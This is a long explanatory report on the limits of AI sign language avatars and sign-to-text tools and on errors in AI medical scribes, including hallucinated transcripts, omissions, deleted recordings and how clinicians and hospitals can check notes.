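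There are more than 200 sign languages, each with its own vocabulary and grammar. American Sign Language (ASL) is a separate language from both English and British Sign Language. Software that turns text into signing can therefore make any error that text translation can, as well as errors in animation.

### Grammar in the face, space and timing

Signers convey meaning with their hands, face, gaze and body at the same time. In ASL, shaking the head while signing "drive" can make a sentence negative without a separate sign for "not", and raised eyebrows can mark the "if" in "if your leg swells". A signer can assign Mary a place on one side and John a place on the other, then move the sign for "give" from Mary's side to John's to show that Mary gave him something.

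Many sign languages also use *mouthings*, silent mouth movements based on spoken words. *Continuous 3D Multi-Channel Sign Language Production via Progressive Transformers* (2021) calls them vital to understanding most sign languages, because they distinguish signs that would otherwise look alike.

An avatar could therefore get every hand movement right and still tell a patient to drive for 48 hours when the message was not to drive. A hearing manager who doesn't sign would see a friendly figure and could judge little beyond how smoothly it moves, which is roughly like judging a text by its fluency.

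Appearance affects deaf viewers too. In *PHOSA* (2026), a study of photorealistic avatars, 20 deaf people compared ten pairs of videos, each pair showing a plain computer-generated body and a realistic human figure making the same movements. They preferred the realistic figure for comprehensibility, clarity of the hands and face, realism and looks, with 84% favouring it on looks. Visible skin and fingers may well make signing easier to follow. But if the movements leave out a headshake, so will both figures, and the realistic one may only make the mistake more convincing.

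### From text to a signing figure

In the most controlled method, a person signs a whole message, a studio records the movement, and an avatar replays it. This uses almost no translation software, but it is expensive and works only for messages someone has thought of in advance.

To sign new text, many systems first convert it into *glosses*, written labels for signs. In *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies*, Tang and Piper (2026) give the example "NAME YOU ?" for "What is your name?" A gloss records which sign to make but usually records little about the face, the use of space or the timing. If the ward's driving ban became "DRIVE 48 HOUR", with the headshake left out, the patient would get the opposite instruction even if every later step worked perfectly.

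The system then looks up each gloss in a dictionary of recorded signs and joins the recordings. The dictionary version of "give" does not move from Mary to John, because the signer recorded it without a specific giver or recipient in mind. Joining signs without natural transitions also produces robotic movement, which deaf viewers tend to dislike.

Some words have no entry in the sign dictionary. An open system called sign.mt originally spelled these out with the hand alphabet. Deaf evaluators found this so tiresome that researchers switched to a version that omits the words. If "swells" had no entry, the patient might learn only that they should call the ward about a leg.

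Other systems skip glosses. A neural network learns from signed videos and their translations to predict the positions of the signer's joints from moment to moment. Such a network could in principle learn headshakes and the use of space, but it needs a lot of data, and collections of signing are small compared with collections of text. *SignRR* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system retrieves movements from real signers and then refines them.

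Both methods usually produce a moving skeleton, a set of points for the joints, hands and face. In the last step, software renders the skeleton as a cartoon figure or a synthetic human. If the points do not capture a mouth shape or which fingers touch, the software must omit or invent that detail. Oncins (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars*, a presentation to a UN telecommunications conference, that facial expressions, posture and natural language are still difficult for avatars.

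A small study in Berlin shows that much can go wrong in the animation alone. In *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability*, Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues (2025) showed nine expert users of German Sign Language an avatar through augmented-reality glasses. The avatar signed six railway announcements that the developers had prepared beforehand. One was that a train due at track 18a would arrive at 18b instead, and that passengers should not board.

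The participants signed back what they had understood, and interpreters translated their answers into spoken German for comparison with the original. Comprehension was low. The avatar lacked mouthings and facial expressions, and its handshapes were indistinct. Letting people resize and move the avatar did not significantly help, though they liked the option. The sentences were prepared beforehand, so live translation cannot explain the result. The interpreters may have introduced some errors, and nine participants are too few for a precise estimate.

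### Scoring signing by turning it back into text

Developers usually test generated signing by having a second model translate it back into text, then comparing the result with the original text, often using BLEU. They seldom test it with deaf viewers first. *Progressive Transformers for End-to-End Sign Language Production* (2020) proposed back-translation as a measure of how understandable the signing is and how much of the content it preserves. The method is still common, and *SignVerse-2M* (2026), which presents two million clips in more than 55 sign languages, uses it as the main test of generated signing while calling it only a broad proxy for preserved meaning.

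As with text, the result depends on both the system that generates the signing and the model that reads it, and models that read signing are much weaker than models that read major written languages. *SignRR* reports that on a collection of everyday Chinese Sign Language, recordings of human signers scored only 5.06 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words. A generator's score of 4 is therefore very weak evidence of whether anyone would understand its signing.

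The second model can also guess, because strong language models can produce likely sentences with little use of the signing. When *Beyond BLEU* (2026) corrupted the signing given to sign-to-text systems, the systems kept a substantial part of their scores. They also get credit for English words such as "the" and "for", which often have no corresponding sign.

This matters most when the test material is predictable. One of the most widely used collections is made up of German television weather forecasts and contains only 1,066 different signs. A model trained on forecasts might recognise "tomorrow" and "north" in garbled signing and guess "rain" from context. A deaf viewer would have no such help with a message about medicine. The 2020 system's back-translator was trained on the same forecasts as the system it evaluated, so the two could also share patterns that no deaf viewer would recognise.

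A back-translation can match the original sentence even when the signing reverses its meaning. *SiLVERScore* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that should sign "Mary gave John a book" but moves "give" in the wrong direction, so that John gives the book to Mary. If the back-translator recognises the people, the book and the verb but misses the direction, it may return the original sentence, and the signing would get a perfect score. In a hospital, the same mistake could reverse who is supposed to call whom.

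Developers who choose systems by these scores may also favour less expressive signing. Imai and colleagues compared the scores with human labels for how intensely each forecast was signed, for example to distinguish heavy rain from light rain. BLEU-4 scores were slightly lower for more intense signing (a correlation of −0.20).

SiLVERScore measures how closely a signed video matches a text directly, instead of translating the video back into text first. It almost always distinguished correct pairings from random ones, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But a random pairing is much easier to detect than a single missing headshake.

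### Comparing the scores with deaf viewers' ratings

Jiang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation*, checked automatic scores against the judgments of 13 deaf native signers of Swiss German, French or Italian sign language. The signers gave 11,471 ratings, from 0 to 100, of translated example sentences. They saw moving skeletons rather than finished avatars, so clothing and faces could not affect their ratings.

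| What the evaluators saw | BLEU-4 after back-translation | Average position error (lower is better) | Deaf evaluators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human signing, shown as a skeleton | 15.05 | Not applicable | 76.6 |
| Dictionary system, missing words spelled out | 3.46 | 0.60 | 22.0 |
| Dictionary system, missing words left out | 6.89 | 1.65 | 30.1 |
| Network that predicts movement directly | 3.44 | 0.29 | 5.1 |

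The back-translation scores correctly put human signing far ahead, but they were little help in choosing between the weaker systems, two of which had almost identical scores despite ratings of 22 and 5. Position error, the average distance between the generated joints and a human signer's, misleadingly favoured the network that deaf evaluators considered nearly worthless, possibly because a figure that stays close to an average pose is never very far from the right one.

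Across all the sentences, BLEU-4 had a 0.21 correlation with the evaluators' ratings, compared with 0.77 between evaluators. Jiang and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.42 by using the back-translation model to calculate the probability of the original text given the signing, instead of using it to generate a translation.

A carefully tuned comparison of hand movements reached a correlation of 0.76 with the ratings, nearly as high as the agreement between people. But it needs a recording of a person signing the same sentence, and a hospital that had one would show patients that recording instead. The comparison also ignores the face, so it could not detect a missing headshake. It mostly separated good systems from bad ones, and among sentences from the same system its correlation was between 0.04 and 0.26.

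The ratings have limits too. The dictionary system scored higher after the researchers let it drop words it did not know, which they acknowledge can lose information. The two versions were not tested on exactly the same sentences, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a hospital that asks deaf viewers only how good a video is could prefer one that omits a warning. It should also ask viewers who have not seen the English what the video tells them to do, as the Berlin researchers did.

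### Signing into text

Recognition systems translate signing into text, so the deployer can understand the output but not the input, the reverse of producing sign language. A receptionist who does not sign can read the English on a phone screen but cannot check it against what the deaf patient signed.

Google first released sign language translation in a consumer product on 12 August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) describes the model, SL2T, which translates ASL into English, initially on the Pixel 11 phone. Deaf people can sign wherever they would otherwise type, or sign their side of a conversation in Google's Live Transcribe app. Google's testers found signing faster and more natural than typing in English.

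The phone tracks points on the signer's body, face and hands and sends only their coordinates to Google's servers, where SL2T turns them into English without glosses. Google trained it on more than 100,000 hours of material in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL. Developers also worked on one-handed signing, since signers often hold the phone in the other hand, and on stopping the model from producing text when nobody is signing.

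SL2T scored 70 on a public test of ASL translation, well above any earlier system. The score comes from BLEURT, a metric trained to assess whether two texts mean the same thing. Human translations have scored 64.6, though perhaps not on exactly the same selection of the test's sentences. A correct translation may be worded differently from the original English, so the higher score does not establish that SL2T understands ASL better than people do.

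*A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) found that BLEURT and AI judges also tended to penalise subtle hallucinations too little when the text read well. The test is also easier than everyday use because certified deaf interpreters signed it after hours of preparation, while a phone user may be signing with one hand at a bus stop.

Google DeepMind published some of SL2T's mistakes. One signed sentence described a feathered, warm-blooded bird of prey with claws like a velociraptor's. SL2T misread "prey", which the signer had spelled out letter by letter, and wrote that the creature "eats grey". It also left out the claws, which the signer had shown with the shape of the hands. In another mistake, it turned games that "kicked off" at ten o'clock into games that start at ten.

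Readers will notice an obvious error like "eats grey", but they are less likely to notice a wrong drug name, and ASL signers often spell out names and technical terms. Someone who signs that a rash went away last week could also be mistranslated as saying that it is going away now. A receptionist can reduce the danger by typing the important points back as questions, such as "Are you allergic to amoxicillin?", and waiting for the patient to confirm. This works only if the patient reads English comfortably, and Google DeepMind notes that deaf people's reading and writing skills vary widely.

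A signer who reads English well can correct a message before sending it, so the tool is safer for drafting a text than for a quick exchange at a counter. If the phone sends only coordinates, it can discard the video immediately. This protects the signer's privacy, but it may leave no source to check if a dispute arises later.

### How a stated limit can disappear

Trade publication Slator reported the release six days after Google announced it, under the headline *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'* (Glenn, 2026). The quoted phrase, which gives the tool's main restriction, does not appear in Google DeepMind's announcement. The announcement mentions "current limitations" and refers to a joint impact report written with an advisory committee of deaf organisations and experts. The phrase is also absent from Google's short user guide, *Here's how to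 use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026).

By 1 December, Google was extending the feature to some Samsung, Motorola and older Pixel phones. In *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter*, Schenck (2026) told readers of the technology site Android Authority that their phone was ready to be their "on-demand ASL interpreter". SL2T cannot sign a reply, so at best it handles one side of an interpreter's job. A nurse who learned about the tool from that article would also not know that it was restricted to low-stakes use.

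A hospital should therefore put the limit in its own instructions, with examples, so that staff know when to stop and call an interpreter. Asking where the toilets are is low-stakes, but describing symptoms, agreeing to surgery or reporting abuse requires an interpreter, even if the conversation began with a question about parking.

### Stations, broadcasts and websites

Organisations have mostly used synthetic signing for short messages that follow a pattern. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, has published weather information signed by a computer-generated character, and the British company Signapse has supplied synthetic signing for railway stations.

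Building announcements from set patterns greatly reduces the checking needed. Suppose a railway uses 40 standard messages, 20 platform numbers and 300 station names. If each message contains one platform and one station, they can form 240,000 announcements (40 × 20 × 300), but deaf reviewers need to approve only 360 recordings. They should also check a sample of complete announcements, because a sign that is clear on its own can be hard to read when software joins it to the next one. The railway must also stop staff from typing in anything new, since nobody has approved the signing for it.

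The World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters made a similar distinction in a 2018 joint statement. They accepted that avatars could suit fixed, pre-recorded customer information, for example in hotels and railway stations, if deaf people had advised on the language. They objected to avatars for information that was live, complex or important to deaf people's lives.

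A change of platform falls between the two. The wording is fixed, but the message is live and a passenger has minutes to act on it. Displaying the written announcement beside the avatar provides some protection because many deaf passengers read the local written language. Unlike most recipients of a translation, they could compare it with the source and notice if one gives track 18a and the other 18b. Passengers who rely on the signing because they read the written language poorly would be less able to catch the error.

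Deployers are tempted to extend synthetic signing to websites, because having a person sign a page that changes every day is expensive. For text that seldom changes, such as how to register with a clinic or make a complaint, a hospital can hire a deaf translator to sign it once on camera. The video will include the translator's facial expressions, mouthings and use of space, and the hospital can keep using it until the text changes. A website therefore needs less synthetic signing than a deployer might expect from the number of pages.

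### Deaf organisations, interpreters and vendors

The European Union of the Deaf's *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) welcomes the prospect of better access but says companies must not develop AI without deaf people's input. Signly, a company that provides signed translations for websites, sponsored the paper. Oncins recommends that deaf people help design avatars, that panels of people evaluate them, and that sign language experts validate the labels on training data.

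Google presents its work as meeting this demand. Sam Sepah, a deaf employee, conceived the project, and deaf partners helped to collect data, test the product and assess its impact. An advisory committee influences Google's priorities, but Google DeepMind does not say that the committee can stop a release, so the committee's role falls short of community validation.

Interpreters worry about being replaced, and efsli, the European Forum of Sign Language Interpreters, warns that companies may use avatars and machine translation to cut costs. Its members have jobs to protect, but they also see misunderstandings that a hearing buyer would miss. Tang and Piper note, however, that researchers often measure AI against human interpreters even though people have questioned the quality of human interpreting.

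The most international evidence on deaf people's views comes from a small survey in *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025). Its 42 respondents had between them lived on five continents; 21 were deaf, 12 were hard of hearing and nine were hearing. Most supported developing sign language technology, but only one had no concerns about it.

The two most common concerns, each chosen by 28 people, were that hearing people would make money from the technology and that few deaf people were leading or contributing to it. Among deaf respondents, 81% chose the first and 71% the second, while 52% were concerned about how well the systems worked. Many of them would therefore still have concerns if the systems became more accurate.

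The survey probably missed some of the people with the most at stake, because it was available only in written languages and the researchers recruited largely through organisations and social media. All four researchers are hearing. They used Google Translate to read answers that were not in English, so they also relied partly on text they could not check.

Tang and Piper interviewed 13 deaf people in China who make sign language videos for deaf and hearing audiences. The creators combined signing with captions, speech and images, and adapted their explanations to viewers with different languages and backgrounds, rather than just translating Chinese sentence by sentence. China has no standardised national sign language, so even a faithful translation into one variety may not suit every viewer. A hospital's videos could likewise include a picture of the blue tablets and a calendar with Friday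 marked, which would give viewers another way to spot a mistake in the signing.

### When no interpreter would come

The best argument for synthetic signing is that there would often be no signing without it. Wasserroth and colleagues cite figures of about 850 sign language interpreters for roughly 80,000 people in Germany, or one for every 94. No railway will post an interpreter on every platform. Written text helps many passengers, but it is a second language for many deaf people. Some respondents to the international survey also saw a use for the technology where no interpreter is available.

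For the same reason, a deaf person may prefer SL2T to passing notes in a shop. The user can choose when to rely on it and switch to typing when it fails. Patients have less choice when a hospital gives them an avatar, because the hospital decides whether to bring in an interpreter.

That decision can change once a cheaper option exists. Maartje De Meulder, a researcher in deaf studies, describes meeting someone at an event who understood that if AI is called even a tentatively acceptable addition to interpreters, governments might take that as permission to abandon interpreting services. Most deaf people worldwide already have little access to interpreters, so those with the strongest reason to accept an imperfect tool may also have the least power to object if it becomes the only service available.

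A hospital can guard against a signing avatar replacing human interpreters by deciding in advance which appointments always require an interpreter and by letting any patient refuse the avatar without losing their place in the queue. It should also compare interpreter bookings before and after introducing the avatar. If bookings fall while the number of deaf patients stays the same, the avatar is probably replacing interpreters.

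## Medical transcription when the recording is gone

An *AI scribe* records a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. If the software deletes the recording, the clinician has little except memory to compare the note with. The clinician did take part in the conversation and can understand every word of the draft, unlike a Somali discharge sheet or a signing avatar.

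AI scribes have spread quickly. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British GPs, 14% were using one, according to *Ambient AI in Primary Care*. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that about 40% of GPs have used one.

### From conversation to signed note

*Beyond human ears* points out that a microphone misses anything silent. A patient who answers a question about allergies by shaking their head leaves no answer on the recording. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes. In a consultation about chest pain, the answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

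Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text, sometimes incorrectly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, from a Dutch cardiology clinic, reports that pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, became the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol became "patient reports no fun". A doctor will notice those errors. Fox and colleagues found a note in which Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine. That error is harder to notice because a doctor might recommend either for itchy skin.

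Next, a language model selects material from the transcript, rewords it and arranges it under headings such as history, examination and plan. Most of a conversation does not belong in a clinical note, so the model has to choose what to include. Fox and colleagues found notes that left out the diagnosis the doctor had just given the patient, and one that listed a planned heart tracing as already done. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone appointments. In another consultation, the doctor mentioned a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint as fitted.

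Once the clinician signs the draft, it becomes part of the medical record, and other staff will treat it as an account of what the clinician saw and heard. After the recording is deleted, no one can find the errors that only a comparison with it would reveal.

| What is left | A misheard drug name | Advice nobody gave | A missing symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and note | Audible on playback | Absent from the recording | Audible on playback |
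| Transcript and note | The transcript probably has the same wrong name | Absent from the transcript, unless the recogniser invented it | Visible, if the recogniser caught it |
| Note only | Someone has to remember, or find the prescription | Someone has to remember | Someone has to remember |

### Invented speech and long pauses

The best-known evidence that speech recognisers invent text comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 13,140 audio clips, averaging ten seconds each, through OpenAI's Whisper. The clips came from research interviews in which people talked about their lives, described pictures or retold fairy tales. The speaker had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, in 5,335 of the clips and no speech impairment in the other 7,805.

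The researchers transcribed the clips with Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. They looked for clips where the two transcripts differed and ran longer than what the person had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time and an egg wash the second. Manual checks confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

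Across the two runs, 312 transcriptions contained invented text, and the researchers classed 38% of them as harmful. About 19% of the 312 involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% gave people false names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated video presenters or directed readers to websites. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

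Whisper produced text that nobody had spoken in 92 of the clips from speakers with aphasia (1.7%) and 95 of the clips from other speakers (1.2%). Koenecke and colleagues think pauses are part of the reason. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. During a pause, the recogniser has almost no speech to transcribe, so it may continue from the text it has already produced.

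The size of this effect is uncertain. In the researchers' regression, raising the silent share of a clip from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.28 (e^(0.951 × 0.26)). But clips with more words were also riskier, and speakers with aphasia used fewer words per clip, so pauses may not explain the whole difference. Koenecke told Healthcare Brew that silence at the start and end of a file seemed to trigger inventions directly, and that trimming it could help. But trimming with a volume threshold set too high could cut off a patient who speaks quietly.

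Whisper had improved by December 2023, when the researchers retested the 187 clips and found inventions in only 12. Chance cannot explain that drop, since 312 of the 374 earlier transcriptions of the same clips had contained them. Speech recognisers from five other companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, produced no comparable inventions on those clips. That comparison favours the other companies, because the researchers had picked the clips on which Whisper failed.

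### Nabla and the deleted recordings

In October 2024, an Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), brought the problem to hospitals' attention. Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers. Schellmann also co-wrote the Whisper study, so the investigation and the study are not independent.

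One researcher said he had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected. This is compatible with a rate of about 1% in short clips. A 15-minute recording contains 90 ten-second stretches. If each stretch had a 1.2% chance of containing invented text, and errors were independent, the recording would have about a two-in-three chance of containing some.

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors could have serious consequences. But companies can build the model into their own products, and a doctor using one may never see the warning. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based scribe from the company Nabla, which estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million medical visits.

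Nabla erased the audio for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla replied that it was working to reduce Whisper's hallucinations and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

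A scribe company can also have a second AI model check each fact in the note against the transcript. This may catch advice that the first model made up while summarising, but it cannot catch words that the speech recogniser invented, because those are already in the transcript.

A second model has more trouble catching missing facts than invented ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the test of three scribes, reports that AI judges are much better at confirming what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. They improved when the researchers gave them a list of facts and asked for a separate verdict on each. But even this method failed when a fact left out of one part of the note appeared in another. If the recording is gone, the list of facts can only come from the transcript or the clinician.

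### How often current scribes are wrong

Fox and colleagues made the most detailed recent count of errors. They captured most of their notes in August 2026, giving three scribes the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, and getting 565 notes. AI models flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 of the notes (31.3%).

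Some of these errors would be rarer in a hospital. The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%.

The rate also depends heavily on how strict the checkers are. On a sample of the same possible errors, the models confirmed 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

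One clinician upheld 20 of 21 findings sampled from the strict count, and another upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 findings mixed in from those the strict count had rejected to be genuine. Either the strict count is too low, or clinicians tend to accept any error they are shown.

Doctors using an AI scribe with real patients reported fewer errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes from a 2024 pilot. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and inventions in 11.5%. In 5.3%, at least one error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians relied on memory and made half of the ratings more than 3.9 hours after the appointment, so they could not have counted an omission if they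 had also forgotten the missing detail.

Studies differ on whether omissions or inventions are the bigger problem. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in four earlier studies with human reviewers, but only 23.1% in the count by Fox and colleagues. Their count used AI to find the errors, which may explain part of the difference, because AI judges easily overlook missing facts. The results are closer when measured by the share of notes with omissions, which was 15.4% for Fox and colleagues and 18% in California.

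Some published rates look much lower because they count errors per sentence. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) comes from researchers linked to a scribe company. According to Fox and colleagues, the study's 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of nearly 13,000 sentences. At that rate, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing invented content if errors were independent.

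Accuracy can count for little when a government chooses AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how a provincial agency had approved 20 vendors, each of which had produced notes from the same two simulated appointments. Notes from nine vendors contained invented material, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and notes from 12 named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen vendors missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one appointment.

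Accuracy made up 4% of the total score and a presence in Ontario made up 30%, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Vendors produced their notes offline, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

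### Human notes, accents and other languages

Clinicians' own notes also contain errors, and the evidence is mixed on whether AI notes are worse. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same appointments. They also cite a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which reviewers rated the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. But 55% of the scribe users in the British GP survey thought their AI notes were better than standard ones, although 32% said errors occurred often or always.

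Nobody seems to have measured how error rates in current scribes differ by accent or language. Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not require test results. Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, expects more errors when several people are talking or when the patient has a complicated history or speaks limited English (Guillaud, 2026, *La transcription automatique en ses limites*). A hospital could check the effect of limited English by comparing error rates for appointments with and without an interpreter. Patients who speak little English would also find it hardest to spot a mistake in an English note.

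### False notes that reached patients

Clinicians in England have failed to catch false statements in several AI-written notes they reviewed. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. One patient was wrongly informed that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination". Another scribe wrote that a doctor had advised a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

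The first error was easy to prove because the test result still existed. Without a recording, proving the second would depend on the doctor remembering the conversation and agreeing with the patient. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman with the same problem, who found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter. A later doctor might well believe the letter over her denial.

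Patients noticed some of these errors after professionals had missed them. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a patient who was also a healthcare professional describes finding a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Healthwatch England received only 44 accounts of scribe use, from people who chose to respond, so these cases do not show how often such errors happen.

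### How much the clinician's review catches

The standard safeguard is for a clinician to check every note. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check notes before adding them to a patient's record and makes staff responsible for their accuracy. Doctors in Canada responded to the Ontario audit by telling JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes.

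The number of serious errors left in patients' records depends on how many the review catches. If 5.3% of all 7,545 notes in the California pilot contained a potentially serious error, there were about 400 such notes. A review that caught 80% of them would leave about 80 in patients' records, and one that caught half would leave about 200. The pilot did not measure the share caught. In another US deployment, described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians also judged safety by auditing their own notes, so errors they missed in both the original review and the audit would not be counted.

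Editing records give only a rough idea of how carefully doctors read the notes. In California, doctors left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged. This does not prove carelessness, because 68% of the notes they rated had no faults to correct. The differences between doctors are more worrying. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, though the gap probably reflects style as well as care.

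People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, even with the source in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists who read mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Interpreting a mammogram is harder for clinicians than remembering which drug they just prescribed, so these figures don't measure how often they would miss errors in notes. But clinicians whose recording has been deleted can't go back to the source, as the radiologists could with the image.

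Doctors checking a note from memory are probably better at catching inventions than omissions. A doctor who reads "continue Prozac" may remember never mentioning it. Another scribe left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and nothing in that note would have reminded the consultant of it. Memory also fades over a busy day, so doctors should review each note before the next patient comes in.

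Doctors have little time to check notes, because saving time is a main reason for buying a scribe. A geriatrician interviewed by JMIR gets home 30 minutes earlier with one. If that doctor sees 20 patients a day, the scribe saves 90 seconds per patient, and replaying a single 15-minute appointment would use up half of the time saved that day. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a randomised trial in which two scribes improved some measures of burnout but still made clinically significant mistakes. Requiring doctors to check every word would take away much of that benefit, and many doctors would probably ignore the rule.

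Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed each note, and the Auditor General recommended that they do so. This would show who was responsible, but a doctor can tick a box without reading the note. Regulators add little protection in England, where 27 scribes are in use. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reports that NHS England's first register, in January 2026, listed 19 suppliers that had certified their own compliance. Stanciuc reports that, as of August, the UK medicines and devices regulator had not classified scribes as medical devices, so they did not have to pass its safety tests before hospitals used them.

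### Making notes easier to check

Software can link each sentence in the note to the moment in the recording that supports it. A doctor could then click on "aspirin allergy" and hear the patient's mumbled answer in a few seconds. Links are less useful for catching omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. Doctors may also trust a linked sentence too much without opening the link. They should therefore play the clips for drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses every time, and the software could mark any sentence it finds no support for.

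Without the audio, hospitals can still check some facts in a note against other records. The prescribing system shows which drug the doctor ordered, the laboratory has the original test result, and the appointment system shows whether the patient came in person. A simple program could flag a physical examination in the note of a telephone call. Such checks would have caught some of the errors above, but not an invented conversation about Prozac, which involved no prescription.

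**Sampling.** A hospital can have someone compare a random sample of notes with complete recordings. This measures the scribe's error rate and, if the reviewer also has the unsigned draft, shows which errors the clinicians missed. If each comparison takes 20 minutes, checking 300 notes takes 100 hours. The form used in California took physicians a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so nearly all the time goes to listening. Reviewers should use the same written standard each time, or a change in strictness could look like a change in the scribe's error rate.

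**Patients as readers.** Unlike someone given a translated discharge sheet, the patient heard the conversation the note is based on. Patients also know their own drugs, relatives and medical history. In another Healthwatch England survey, one in four adults had spotted errors in their NHS records (Pharmacy Business, *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*). But some patients cannot read the note or get online, and an ill person may not feel able to challenge a doctor. Reading a false diagnosis is also distressing, so the clinician should check the note before the patient sees it.

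### How long to keep the recording

Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy. A recording contains everything the patient said, including what a clinician would leave out of the note as medically irrelevant, along with the patient's voice and perhaps the voices of relatives. If stolen, it could expose an affair, a crime or a plan to leave a violent partner. Before AI scribes, doctors wrote notes without recording the visit, and patients could assume that their exact words would not leave the room.

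Patients who expect the software to store their words may say less, and an accurate note is of little use if the patient left out the main problem. In a poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. Some people also object to who receives the audio. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to let a health network share a recording of her child's appointment with technology companies.

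Deleting the audio does not remove every privacy risk. In 2024, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients at an Ontario hospital, then sent the notes to current and former employees. Those notes would have existed even if the tool had erased the audio. A false note can also violate a patient's privacy by spreading a damaging claim that the patient cannot disprove without the recording.

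The cost of storage is a weak reason to delete recordings. At 32 kilobits per second, a common rate for compressed speech, a 15-minute appointment takes up 3.6 megabytes. At that size, the seven million visits Nabla had transcribed by 2024 would take up about 25 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. Security, staff time and handling requests for recordings would cost more than storage.

A reasonable compromise is to keep recordings for a few weeks, long enough for the patient to read the note and question it. The hospital could hold them on its own systems, log every playback and bar the vendor from using them for training. It would delete them automatically at the end of that period unless someone disputed the note, and let patients ask for immediate deletion or switch the scribe off. These protections reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it, and a court might still order the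 hospital to hand over a recording.

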